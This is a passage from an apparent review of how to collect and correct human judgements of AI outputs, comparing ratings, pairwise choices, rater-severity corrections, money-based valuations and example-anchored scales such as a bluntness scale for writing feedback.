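| ada and human | Human better | 42.0% (10% level) | −0.82 (1% level) |
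| babbage and ada | babbage better | 68.8% (1% level) | +0.64 (1% level) |
| curie and babbage | curie better | 63.0% (1% level) | +0.32 (not significant) |
| davinci and curie | davinci better | 57.5% (1% level) | +0.24 (not significant) |
| human and davinci | No difference | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 (10% level) |

The researchers treated any result that reached the 10 per cent level as significant, and on that basis the estimates recovered all five expected preferences and the ratings only two. At the more usual 5 per cent level, the count would be four for the estimates and three for the ratings. The estimates would no longer show the human's advantage over ada, and the ratings would show no significant difference between the human and davinci, which was the expected result.

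The average ratings also put the four models in the expected order, although two of the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Each rating concerned one story, while each estimate drew on five stories per writer, so the ratings probably contained more chance variation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that their tests had enough power to rule out this explanation, and that the problem lies in the ratings themselves. But they calculated that power from the differences they had observed. If the tests could nearly always detect differences of that size, these two would have been significant.

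The expected preferences weren't an entirely fair standard either. It was reasonable to expect larger models to write better stories, but training matters too. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, for example, preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to a differently trained one with 175 billion. The expectation about davinci and the human came from a study in which people could not tell human text from davinci's, but people might still like one more than the other. The researchers had also cut the human stories to no more than the length of the longest machine-written story for the same prompt, and a story without its ending may well be worse. Davinci's higher ratings may therefore have been correct.

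The question's wording may have contributed to the expected result. In all three comparisons between models, the question named the larger model first, so a habit of answering above 50 would have produced that result. In a later experiment with images, the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and found that some annotators were reluctant to answer below 50. They removed people whose two answers contradicted each other, which they had not done in the story experiment.

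Asking people to judge whole models avoids some of the assumptions behind averaging ratings. In an average, a very good output can make up for a very bad one, but someone might refuse to use a chatbot that is occasionally offensive, however good its other outputs are. People judging whole models can decide how much a rare failure matters. However, the estimates measure how sure people are that one model is better, not how much better it is. Developers also need scores for individual outputs to train a reward model, and this method doesn't provide them.

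### Why people give different numbers

In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative work by teams, four raters scored the same 148 submissions. One rater's scores averaged 3.05 and another's 5.36, although all four ranked the submissions fairly similarly. Because every rater scored every submission, the harshest rater lowered all the teams' scores by about the same amount, so the comparison between teams remained fair. If each rater had scored a different quarter of the submissions, teams assigned to the harshest rater would have looked worse than they were.

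Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, call this tendency severity. They also describe centrality, the habit of staying near the middle of the scale, such as using only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale. This makes good and bad outputs look more alike. People can also differ in where they move from one score to the next. In *VetScore* (2026), annotators judged how harmful claims in answers to veterinary questions could be, and their thresholds between scores differed substantially.

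Ratings can also differ because rating criteria often have several valid interpretations, so more than one rating may be reasonable, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. An annotator who gives the blunt output a 4 may be harsh with everything, or may particularly dislike bluntness. A developer would want to correct for the harshness but keep the dislike, and cannot tell from a single 4 which of them explains the rating.

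### Correcting for differences between people

A common correction is to standardise each person's scores. The developer subtracts the person's average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of that person's scores. If one annotator gives three outputs 7, 8 and 9, and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, both sets become −1.2, 0 and 1.2 after standardising.

Rescaling annotators' ratings to make them comparable works only if their scales differ by a shift and a stretch. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers who score from 0 to 1. The first reviewer's 0.2 means the same as the second's 0.1, but the first's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. A shift and stretch that matched both pairs would turn the first reviewer's 0.4 into 1.7, which is off the scale.

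Standardising also assumes that people saw outputs of similar quality. If one annotator saw only excellent outputs, the correction would make those outputs look average. A person's average and standard deviation are also unreliable when they have rated only a few outputs. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who found that normalising reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful". The correction can also remove real differences, since someone who cares strongly about the outputs ends up with the same spread of scores as someone who barely cares.

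Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a proof that scores from different people can be combined if everyone agrees on the best and worst outputs and gives them the same two values. Showing example outputs at both ends of the scale is one way to encourage this.

A more detailed correction estimates each annotator's habits together with the quality of the outputs. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use a model from educational testing, in which the logarithm of the odds of giving a score k instead of the score just below it is:

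ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Difficulty is how hard it is to score well on the dimension being rated, and the threshold is specific to the annotator and the step on the scale. If one annotator's severity is 1.10 higher than another's, their odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are a third as large. The method requires annotators to rate some of the same outputs, because otherwise a harsh annotator can't be distinguished from a lenient one who saw worse outputs.

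Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied this correction to 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries from an early OpenAI project. A model called T5 had the highest simple average. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above it, one of which had happened to get severe raters. But the researchers fitted the correction separately for each source of summaries because a joint version did not work, which makes comparisons between sources less reliable. They call the result a proof of concept.

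Wang and Shah prove that keeping only each person's ranking discards useful information, even when a developer knows nothing about how people use the scale. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give a good output 9 and a poor one 8, while a severe reviewer would give them 4 and 3. Each reviewer scores one output, assigned at random. If the lenient reviewer gets the good output, the scores are 9 and 3, and the better output has the higher score. Otherwise the scores are 8 and 4, and the worse output has the higher score. Always choosing the output with the higher score is therefore no better than guessing.

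But the gap is larger when the higher-scoring output is the better one, because the better output then also had the more lenient reviewer. Wang and Shah's method picks the higher-scoring output with a probability that grows with the gap. One of their suggested formulas gives a probability of 93 per cent for a gap of 6 and 90 per cent for a gap of 4, so the method is right 51.4 per cent of the time. The gain is small, but the method guarantees some gain whatever scales the reviewers use, as long as each reviewer gives better outputs higher scores. Wang and Shah warn that people who do quick online tasks may not be that consistent.

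### Finer scales, reference outputs and money

A finer scale reduces rounding. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues had people from 75 countries hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants wrote an opening prompt, saw up to four outputs from different models, and rated each by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The researchers recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on it or try to match earlier scores. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

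On such a scale, rounding can reverse the order of two models only if their average values differ by less than one point in 100. But the scale does not correct for differences in how severely people rate. One person may use only the bottom tenth of the slider and another only the top tenth. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating is more demanding than choosing, which adds noise to each person's answers, and that scores are harder to compare between people.

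People asked to type a score from 0 to 100 may not use every point. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* that AI models asked for scores in this range often choose multiples of five or ten. If annotators do the same, the scale has at most about 20 usable points. A slider without visible numbers should reduce this rounding.

For years, the organisers of the main annual machine translation competition asked people to rank outputs. In 2016, according to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, they tried ratings from 0 to 100, which ordered the systems much as rankings did. They adopted the ratings the next year, partly because these also measured absolute quality.

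In magnitude estimation, the annotator scores an output relative to a reference. If the reference output counts as 100, an output that seems twice as good gets 200. The scale needs no top score, so a better output can always get a higher one. The reference gives annotators one point in common but doesn't fix the size of the steps, so two annotators who agree that an output is clearly better than the reference may still score it 120 and 300. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore consider a single reference only a partial solution.

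Whitfill and Slocum use money as the scale, because five dollars is worth five times as much as one. They asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse output with the better one in more than 25,000 pairs. Replacing an error message with a full answer about data structures was valued at 6.34, and replacing an explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a slightly more formal one at 0.13. Annotators reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing between outputs.

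A model trained on these amounts predicted further amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices. The test favours the new method because, as with Wilde and colleagues' slider, it used the same kind of answer that the method was trained on. Nobody paid the amounts, and a dollar means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation to allow for this, but doing so also removes differences in how much people care. The amounts measure the gap between two outputs, so unlike ratings they do not show whether either is acceptable.

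### Scores from written explanations

Two annotators may notice the same fault in an answer but rate it differently, or give the same rating for different reasons. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rate answers about news articles as complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing everything, and to explain each rating. They then had GPT-4 turn each rating and explanation into a score from 0 to 100, following a guide that took off 5 to 30 points for missing minor details and at least 40 for a missing major part. A developer can write or change such a guide after collecting the ratings.

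Three experts used the same guide to score 145 of the judgements. GPT-4's scores differed from the experts' average by 8.1 points, compared with 10.1 points for a fixed conversion of the four labels to 100, 70, 30 and 0. The improvement came from answers missing minor information, where the error was 7.9 points with GPT-4 and 15.1 with the fixed conversion. GPT-4 did worse than the fixed conversion on answers missing major information, with an error of 14.4 points compared with 12.8.

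Most of the overall gain came from spacing the labels better. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced each answer's individual score with GPT-4's average score for its label, the error was 8.4, almost as low as with individual scores. The averages were 100 for "complete", 78.6 for "missing minor", 50.9 for "missing major" and 0 for "missing all", so the last step was more than twice as large as the first. Rescaling hardly changed agreement between annotators, whose rank correlation was 0.33 before and 0.32 afterwards. The researchers wanted to keep genuine disagreements. Even experts reading the same explanations with the same guide differed from one another by 13 to 22 points on average when major information was missing.

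## When choices and ratings disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with choices on 500 pairs of outputs and found that the two formats gave different results for most of them. For example, an annotator who rates one output 8 and another 6 may not pick the first when they see both together. Developers rely on the two formats agreeing when they turn ratings into choices, or when they train a model on one kind of answer and test it with the other.

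### Counting the disagreements

The outputs came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. Thirteen people rated single outputs from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw pairs and picked the better output or "equal", which they were told on screen to use sparingly. Four people answered each query, and the researchers combined three of their answers. To compare the formats, the researchers counted the higher-rated output in each pair as the winner and equal ratings as a tie. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each combination of results.

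| | People chose output 1 | People chose output 2 | Choices tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 had the higher rating | 13.1 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Output 2 had the higher rating | 6.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Ratings tied | 12.4 | 15.1 | 13.3 |

The formats disagreed on 59.4 per cent of pairs. (The study's introduction gives 58 per cent for people, but according to its tables that figure is for GPT-3.5, which answered the same queries.) In most of the disagreements, which made up 45.0 per cent of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. In 14.2 per cent of all pairs, the ratings favoured one output and the choices favoured the other.

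Some of the ties probably come from rounding. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, they rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number, and they seem to have done the same here. Averages of 5.0 and 5.33 would both become 5, even if everyone who saw the two outputs together preferred the second. Reversals are harder to explain. Among pairs for which both formats gave a winner, the winners differed 34 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

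But different people gave the ratings and the choices, and people disagree even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others, giving a full point for a match and half a point when only one side had a tie. The score was 62.7 per cent. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1 per cent, so the choices matched the ratings about as well as one person's choices matched other people's. The format probably still had some effect, because combining three people's answers removes some chance variation and should have produced a better match, but it probably doesn't explain the whole 59.4 per cent.

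People also change their answers when the same question is repeated. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between outputs after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same output in 68.0 per cent of cases. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first called the output much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. Any comparison of formats needs a baseline like this, because many answers would change even if the format stayed the same.

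Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators to explain their answers. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling that was 15 to 30 words long and named each of two people only once. Neither output contained a blank. One was a short question about who was better at peeling oranges, and the other was a longer story that gave away the answer. Two of the three people who chose between the outputs picked the story, one of them because they found the short question boring in comparison. The raters gave the short question 4, 4 and 5, and the story 2, 1 and 2, complaining that the story was too long and repeated the names. The raters mostly checked each output against the instructions, while the people choosing paid more attention to how the outputs differed.

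### Whether each format favours models trained on it

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the feedback format affects the resulting models. They collected a larger set of ratings and choices from GPT-3.5 and trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the choices. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 outputs and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People compared the selected outputs with those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model.

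The choice-trained model did better when people judged by choosing. Its selections won 45.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for the ratings-trained model's selections and 33.9 per cent for random Alpaca outputs. When people judged by rating, the ratings-trained model did better, improving on a random output by 5.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the choice-trained model.

The researchers conclude that each format favours models trained on that format. The human results support this only for choices. The choice-trained model led by 5.9 points when people chose between outputs, but when people gave ratings, the models differed by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. A developer could therefore conclude that training on choices is better or that it makes no difference, depending on which format was used for the evaluation.

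The pattern was clearer when the researchers used a different reward model and had GPT-3.5 judge the results. Its ratings favoured the ratings-trained model by 47.7 to 42.0 per cent, and its choices favoured the choice-trained model by 47.3 to 43.9. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the ratings and choices used to train the reward models, so each had learned to predict GPT-3.5's own answers in one of the formats. The training formula does not seem to be the cause, because each format still favoured the model trained on it when the researchers converted the ratings into choices and trained both models with the same loss.

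### Why another dataset shows close agreement

Wang and colleagues found that choices and ratings matched much more closely in the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data. The strength of annotators' preference for one output over another had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in the outputs' helpfulness ratings. When annotators strongly preferred an output, its rating was usually 3 or 4 points higher than the other's on the five-point scale.

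One likely reason is that the same people gave both answers in one sitting. They rated each of the two outputs on several dimensions, then said which was better. Someone who has just rated two outputs 4 and 2 will probably choose the first, if only to be consistent. The choice may partly repeat the ratings, so the high correlation doesn't show that one group's ratings would match another group's choices.

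The researchers also removed outliers before averaging the answers, and dropped the pairs on which people were most divided, where the formats would be most likely to give conflicting results.

The two studies also measured agreement differently. A correlation depends heavily on pairs with a large difference in quality and is barely affected by conflicts between a tie and a slight preference. In Wang and colleagues' data, 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had a consistent preference for one output. Bansal and colleagues would have counted all of these as disagreements.

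A better test has the same people use each format on separate occasions. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) did this with professional translators in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. The same three people judged each translation in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations or calling a tie. The researchers turned the marked errors into scores, with worse errors counting for more.

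| Formats compared | What differs between them | Agreement on which translation is better |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors separately and side by side | Whether people see the other translation | 63.5% |
| Marking errors side by side and choosing | The kind of answer | 62.8% |
| Marking errors separately and choosing | Both | 55.4% |

Seeing the other translation therefore had about as large an effect as changing the kind of answer. Some of the disagreement must again be chance, but the translators did not repeat any format, so the amount is unknown. They also marked the single translations in 2023 and did the rest in 2024.

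The formats agreed much better about whole translation systems. Song and colleagues compared ten pairs of systems, and all three formats put nine of the pairs in the same order. In the tenth, the choices favoured the other system, but the difference was not statistically significant. Random errors cancel out over many translations, so a developer who only wants to know which of two models is better may get the same result from choices as from ratings. A bias that shifts all the answers in one direction, such as a preference for longer outputs when people see two together, would not cancel out.

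The translations came from systems entered in a 2023 competition, and Bansal and colleagues' outputs came from a model far weaker than current ones. Conflicts might be more common with today's strongest models if their outputs are closer in quality. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the two ratings differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats gave the same winner and 1.28 points when they gave different winners. The difference between these averages is small, so closeness explains only some of the conflicts.

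### When the answer format changes what people value

Psychologists knew long before language models that people can prefer one option when they choose between two and the other when they value each separately. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

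The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they later put a higher price on the safe bet only 6 per cent of the time. Carelessness would have produced more reversals of this second kind. The students had also felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the others.

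Real stakes reduced the effect but did not remove it. In an experiment with 14 students who played the bets for money and were reminded of their earlier answers, students who chose a safe bet still reversed their preference 56 per cent of the time by pricing the long shot higher. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times, but had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same kind of reversal among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

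Their explanation is that people who name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and don't lower it enough to account for the odds and the possible loss. A large prize therefore has too much influence on the price. People who choose between two bets don't start from a dollar amount in this way.

The same thing could happen with AI outputs. Suppose a user asks how to reduce a heating bill. One output suggests a change that will almost certainly save $40 a year, and another suggests a change that could save $300 but doesn't work in most houses. An annotator might choose the first output but put a higher dollar value on the second when asked what each is worth, because $300 is an obvious number to start from. Whitfill and Slocum's method also asks for amounts of money, but it may be less prone to this problem because annotators see both outputs and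 put a price on the difference.

The experiments with bets are weaker evidence about ratings. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already found that people's ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on the odds, as their choices do, but the prices they give don't. Their work shows that the kind of answer can change how much weight people give to a property, but not that a rating from one to ten will conflict with a choice. A rating might have a similar starting point when an output contains something easy to count. For example, an annotator who notices that an output meets seven of ten requirements may start from a 7.

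### When the other output changes what people notice

People usually rate one output at a time, but a choice always involves at least two. Psychologists call these separate and joint evaluation, a distinction that Christopher Hsee studied. Some properties are hard to judge without a comparison, so they count for more when people see two items side by side.

Suppose a user asks which documents they need for a visa. One output lists four documents in clear prose, and another lists seven in clumsy prose. An annotator who sees only the first can't tell that it leaves out three documents, and might give it an 8. The second might get a 6 because its prose is clumsy. An annotator who sees both together notices the three extra documents and chooses the second.

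The translators in Song and colleagues' study behaved similarly. When two English translations of a Chinese text contained the same error, the translators marked the same words in both 27 per cent of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68 per cent of the time if they saw them side by side. The researchers also reviewed 50 passages and found many errors of meaning that the translators had marked when they saw the translations side by side but missed when they saw one alone.

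Bansal and colleagues tried to separate the effect of seeing two outputs from the effect of the scale. They showed people both outputs and had them rate each from 1 to 7. The winner differed from the one under separate ratings, counting ties as before, in 58 per cent of 500 pairs. Showing the outputs together on the same scale therefore produced about as much disagreement as switching to choices. This fits the idea that joint evaluation matters, but the separate ratings were not repeated, so much of the 58 per cent could be chance.

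Chatbot users normally see one output, so separate ratings are closer to their experience. But a user who liked an answer is still worse off if it left out a required document and their visa application fails as a result. Joint evaluation can also mislead if the three extra documents are unnecessary, because the longer list will look more thorough to anyone who doesn't know the rules. Annotators need to know which documents are required, whichever format is used.

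### Reliability and time

When the formats disagree, a developer might prefer the one that gives more consistent answers. Three studies compared them on different material. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked people how positive 3,207 words and phrases were, using either a nine-point rating scale or best–worst scaling with sets of four. Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *To Rate or Not To Rate*, asked 100 people how human-like an animated character's gestures looked. Each person judged ten pairs of video clips in both formats. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and then, after two days' rest, choose between paintings in pairs.

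| Study | Reliability of choices | Reliability of ratings | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | 0.98 | 0.95 | Not measured |
| Wolfert and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.62 | 25 seconds per page for choices, 31 for ratings |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.80 | 0.70 | 108 hours for choices, 7 for ratings |

Each study measured reliability differently, with 1 as a perfect score, so the figures can be compared only within a row. Choices were more reliable than ratings in all three studies.

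Kiritchenko and Mohammad collected the same number of answers in each format, and found that best–worst scaling needed only 30 per cent as many answers to match the reliability of ratings. The advantage was largest for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases that contained a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and only 0.17 with ratings. The two formats' scores were essentially uncorrelated for those phrases, although they correlated at 0.93 across all terms. Annotators also changed their own ratings 37 per cent of the time when they saw a term again a few minutes to a few days later.

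The saving may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted picking the best and worst of four terms as one answer. With AI outputs, each such answer would require reading four outputs, while a rating requires reading one.

In the gesture study, choices may have been faster partly because people could play both clips at once, which the rating page did not allow. The rankings from the two formats agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.44, so about 72 per cent of pairs of clips were in the same order in both. The same people used both formats, so differences between groups cannot explain the disagreement. Random error can explain part of it, and the wording may too, since one question was about the character's movements and the other was about how human-like "the agent" was.

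The experts' choices took 15 times as long as their ratings, mainly because each expert rated 50 paintings but compared 612 pairs, half of all possible pairs. Judging one pair took about as long as judging one painting. With the same hours, the researchers could have paid for many more raters. Three experts' ratings took about an hour and a half in total and had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratings of all five. One expert's choices took about seven hours and had a correlation of 0.86 with the choices of all five. These two correlations use different standards, and three experts naturally resemble a group of five that includes them. Even so, the higher reliability of choices in the table doesn't mean they are the better use of a fixed budget.

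### Using choices and ratings together

A developer who has both ratings and choices can train on both. Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on choices. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of outputs in which the model has to give the better output a higher score. It scored 93.7 per cent, compared with 93.0 for ratings alone and 92.7 for the best model trained on choices alone.

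The gain is small. The model trained only on choices did no better than the one trained only on ratings, although RewardBench tests models on choices and Bansal and colleagues' results would therefore suggest an advantage. This may be because Wang and colleagues' annotators gave both kinds of answer together, or because many RewardBench pairs contain one clearly right answer, as when a correct solution to a mathematics problem is paired with an incorrect one.

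Zhao and colleagues used choices to put the paintings in order and ratings to give that order a scale. They used paintings that the experts had rated 2, 3 or 4 with little disagreement as reference points. A computer then went through the choices repeatedly, raising a painting's score when it won and lowering it when it lost. After each round, it moved the reference points' scores part of the way back towards the scores that matched their ratings. Finally, it converted all the scores to the scale from 1 to 5.

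For example, suppose choices give outputs A, B and C scores of 2.2, 1.1 and 0. Annotators agree on a rating of 8 for A and 4 for C, but their ratings of B range from 3 to 9. Converting the scores to ratings in a straight line gives B a 6, because its score is halfway between the other two. If annotators had instead rated A 3 and C 1, the same choices would give B a 2, and the developer would know that all three outputs were bad.

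Zhao and colleagues checked their scores against those from a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 when neither method used the fixed points. But both methods used the same choices and fixed points, so their agreement shows only that the formula matters little. If the experts had agreed on a wrong rating for a fixed point, both methods would have reproduced the error.

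Annotators could make fewer comparisons by rating every output first and then choosing only between outputs with the same rating. If 50 outputs were spread evenly over five ratings, this would take 225 comparisons, instead of 1,225 to compare every pair. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it would settle nearly half of the ties. However, it could not correct a wrong rating, because annotators would never compare that output with those rated higher or lower.

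## Placing example outputs at labelled positions on a scale

Annotators usually have to decide for themselves what a 7 on a rating scale means. A developer can partly define the scale by showing anchor examples beside some of the numbers, so that a 7 means "about as blunt as this reply". People can also use the examples to say how they want a model to behave, by choosing a point on the scale instead of describing a tone.

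### One scale and three questions

Suppose a developer wants to know how bluntly an assistant should criticise users' writing. The annotator reads that a user has asked for comments on a job application letter. The letter opens with a long story about the user's childhood and never mentions their experience in sales. A scale below this description runs from 1 (very gentle) to 10 (very blunt), with four invented replies at stated positions.

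| Position | Reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | You might perhaps consider whether the childhood story could be a little shorter. There may also be room for a line about your sales work, if you like. |
| 4 | The childhood story could be shorter, because it delays your main point a little. I would also add something about your sales work, which you don't mention yet. |
| 7 | The childhood story is too long and delays your main point. You also left out your sales work, which is a serious gap. Shorten the story and add the work. |
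| 10 | The childhood story is far too long and ruins the opening. Without your sales work, this letter is useless. Cut the story down and put the work in. |

The developer could ask, "Where on this scale does this new reply belong?" If the reply is "Shorten the childhood story and mention your sales work", an annotator might place it at 6. The answer describes the reply, so someone who hates blunt criticism and someone who enjoys it should give about the same number, and if they don't, the scale is unclear.

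The developer could instead ask, "Where on this scale should the assistant be when it comments on your writing?" The answer is the person's ideal point. One person can answer 3 and another 9 without either being mistaken. People can also answer 6 when the screen shows no reply at 6. They then have to imagine one, and a real reply at 6 may be harsher than they expected.

A third question is, "Which of these four replies would you want to receive?" People judge real texts and don't have to imagine anything, but they can only pick one of four positions. Someone whose ideal point is 2.6 and someone whose ideal point is 5.4 would both pick the reply at 4, because it is the closest. People might also pick a reply for a reason unrelated to bluntness, such as a phrase they like.

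A developer needs both placements and ideal points to decide how to change a model. If annotators place the model's current replies at about 4 and users want 6, the model should be somewhat blunter. Without the placements, the developer wouldn't know whether the replies were already at 6.

### Building the scale

Thurstone, in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), worked out much of the method for opinions on subjects such as war and prohibition. Thurstone's team collected 100 to 150 written opinions, edited them down to between 80 and 100, and asked two or three hundred people to sort them into eleven evenly spaced piles, from one extreme to the other. Only the middle pile and the two end piles had labels. For statements about war, these judges decided how pacifist or militarist each one was, not whether they agreed with it. A statement's position on the scale was the median of their placements.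 Other people could then mark the statements they agreed with.

In 1963, Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall adapted example-based scales to job performance. A behaviourally anchored rating scale has descriptions of things an employee might do beside its numbers. People who know the job collect examples of good and bad work and sort them into dimensions. A second group receives the examples in mixed order and sorts them again. The designers discard any example that too few people return to its original dimension, with a cutoff often between 50 and 75 per cent. Experts rate how effective each remaining behaviour is, and the designers keep those for which the experts' ratings are similar, for instance with a standard deviation below 1.5. Sprecher's *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (1965) applied Smith and Kendall's scales to engineers and used factor analysis,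 which finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, to split a general rating into components.

The bluntness scale can follow the same steps, starting with a definition. "Harsh" could mean direct, rude or hard to please. The developer might define bluntness as how directly and strongly a reply states what is wrong with the writing. This definition excludes insults and the number of faults the reply finds. In a similar example from Thurstone, the opinion that prohibition has made people smoke more is about prohibition, but it doesn't belong on a scale of how far the law should restrict drinking.

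Both ends of the scale need labels that describe something a person could want. Few people would ask for a "cruel" assistant, so a scale from "kind" to "cruel" would partly measure people's willingness to choose an unpleasant word. Labels such as "very gentle" and "very blunt" are fairer.

Writing the examples is probably the hardest step, because they should differ only in bluntness. It is easy to introduce other differences by adding praise to the gentler replies or calling the writer lazy in the blunter ones. A person who then rejects the reply at 10 may be rejecting the insult. All four replies in the table therefore make the same two criticisms at about the same length. Even so, the reply at 10 calls the letter useless, which some people may read as a different verdict rather than a blunter wording of the same one.

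People who did not write the replies should then place them without seeing the intended positions. The developer might give 40 people 20 replies in random order and keep four. If a reply's median placement is 7 and the middle half of its placements run from 6.5 to 7.5, it is a good example of a 7. If another reply has the same median but the middle half of its placements run from 4 to 9, people disagree too much about how blunt it is to use it as an example. Thurstone suggested this spread as a measure of ambiguity. The developer could also ask a second group whether each reply mainly illustrates bluntness, rudeness or something else, as in Smith and Kendall's method.

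Thurstone proposed two further tests that would suit AI outputs. One was to build the same scale twice, once with militarists as judges and once with pacifists, to check whether the judges' own opinions affected where they placed the statements. A developer could similarly compare how people who like blunt criticism and people who don't place the same replies. The other test was to check whether people endorse two statements at the same position about equally often. If they endorse one much more often, something besides the intended dimension is affecting their answers. Likewise, if two replies are both placed at 7 for bluntness and nearly everyone prefers the first, they differ in something else that matters to people.

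### Example sets for scoring essays

Essay scorers have long worked from examples. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) used student essays with scoring guides that each contained 10 to 18 example essays. They gave AI raters only three of these, with a high, a medium and a low score. On one essay question, this reduced GPT-4o's rank agreement with the human scores from 0.437 to 0.387, but a Llama model's agreement hardly changed (0.576 to 0.571). On another question, GPT-4o's agreement fell only from 0.695 to 0.687. Three examples can therefore work nearly as well as the full set, though not in every case.

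The researchers also added examples to guides that had none. These guides asked for separate scores for five qualities, such as organisation and word choice. On the first essay question, adding three examples and some extra context raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all five qualities (from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice). The same change lowered the Llama model's agreement on four of the five (from 0.547 to 0.507 for word choice). The examples and context were added together, so either could be responsible. The human scores were already in the dataset, so the experiment shows how examples affect AI raters, not people.

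The three added essays were high, medium or low on every quality at once. That makes them easy to recognise as good or bad, but a rater cannot learn what poor word choice alone looks like from an essay that also has poor organisation and spelling. The rater could match new essays to it by their spelling instead. The blunt reply with an added insult has the same fault.

For a second task, instruction following, Huynh and colleagues positioned examples more simply. They gave scores of 5, 3 and 1 to outputs that met all, half or none of the requirements in a prompt. A developer can calculate positions like this, instead of asking people for them, when the dimension is a count, but bluntness has no comparable items to count.

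### Whether the examples improve ratings

*Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of people who handle search dogs, argues that examples should help because raters compare what they see with their own idea of each level, and these ideas differ. Examples should bring these ideas closer together and encourage raters to use the whole scale. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues, 2017) reports that in job interviews, such scales are associated with more reliable and less biased ratings, and with better predictions. The examples may not account for all of this difference, because employers who build these scales may also train their interviewers better.

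A scale can lose some of these benefits when it is used in a new setting. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another* compares a Smith and Kendall scale developed elsewhere with a simpler numbered one. Raters using the Smith and Kendall scale agreed slightly more and felt slightly more confident, but they were significantly more lenient and worse at telling good performers from bad ones. The paper suggests that this was because they had not helped build the scale and some examples did not fit their setting. A developer who wrote anchor examples for job application letters should therefore test them again before using them for poems or computer code.

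Schwab, Heneman and Decotiis reviewed the research on behaviourally anchored scales in 1975 and concluded that the scales' main strength may be the dimensions that designers identify while building them, more than the examples beside the numbers. If that holds for AI outputs, a developer who carefully distinguishes bluntness from rudeness may benefit considerably even without showing anyone an example.

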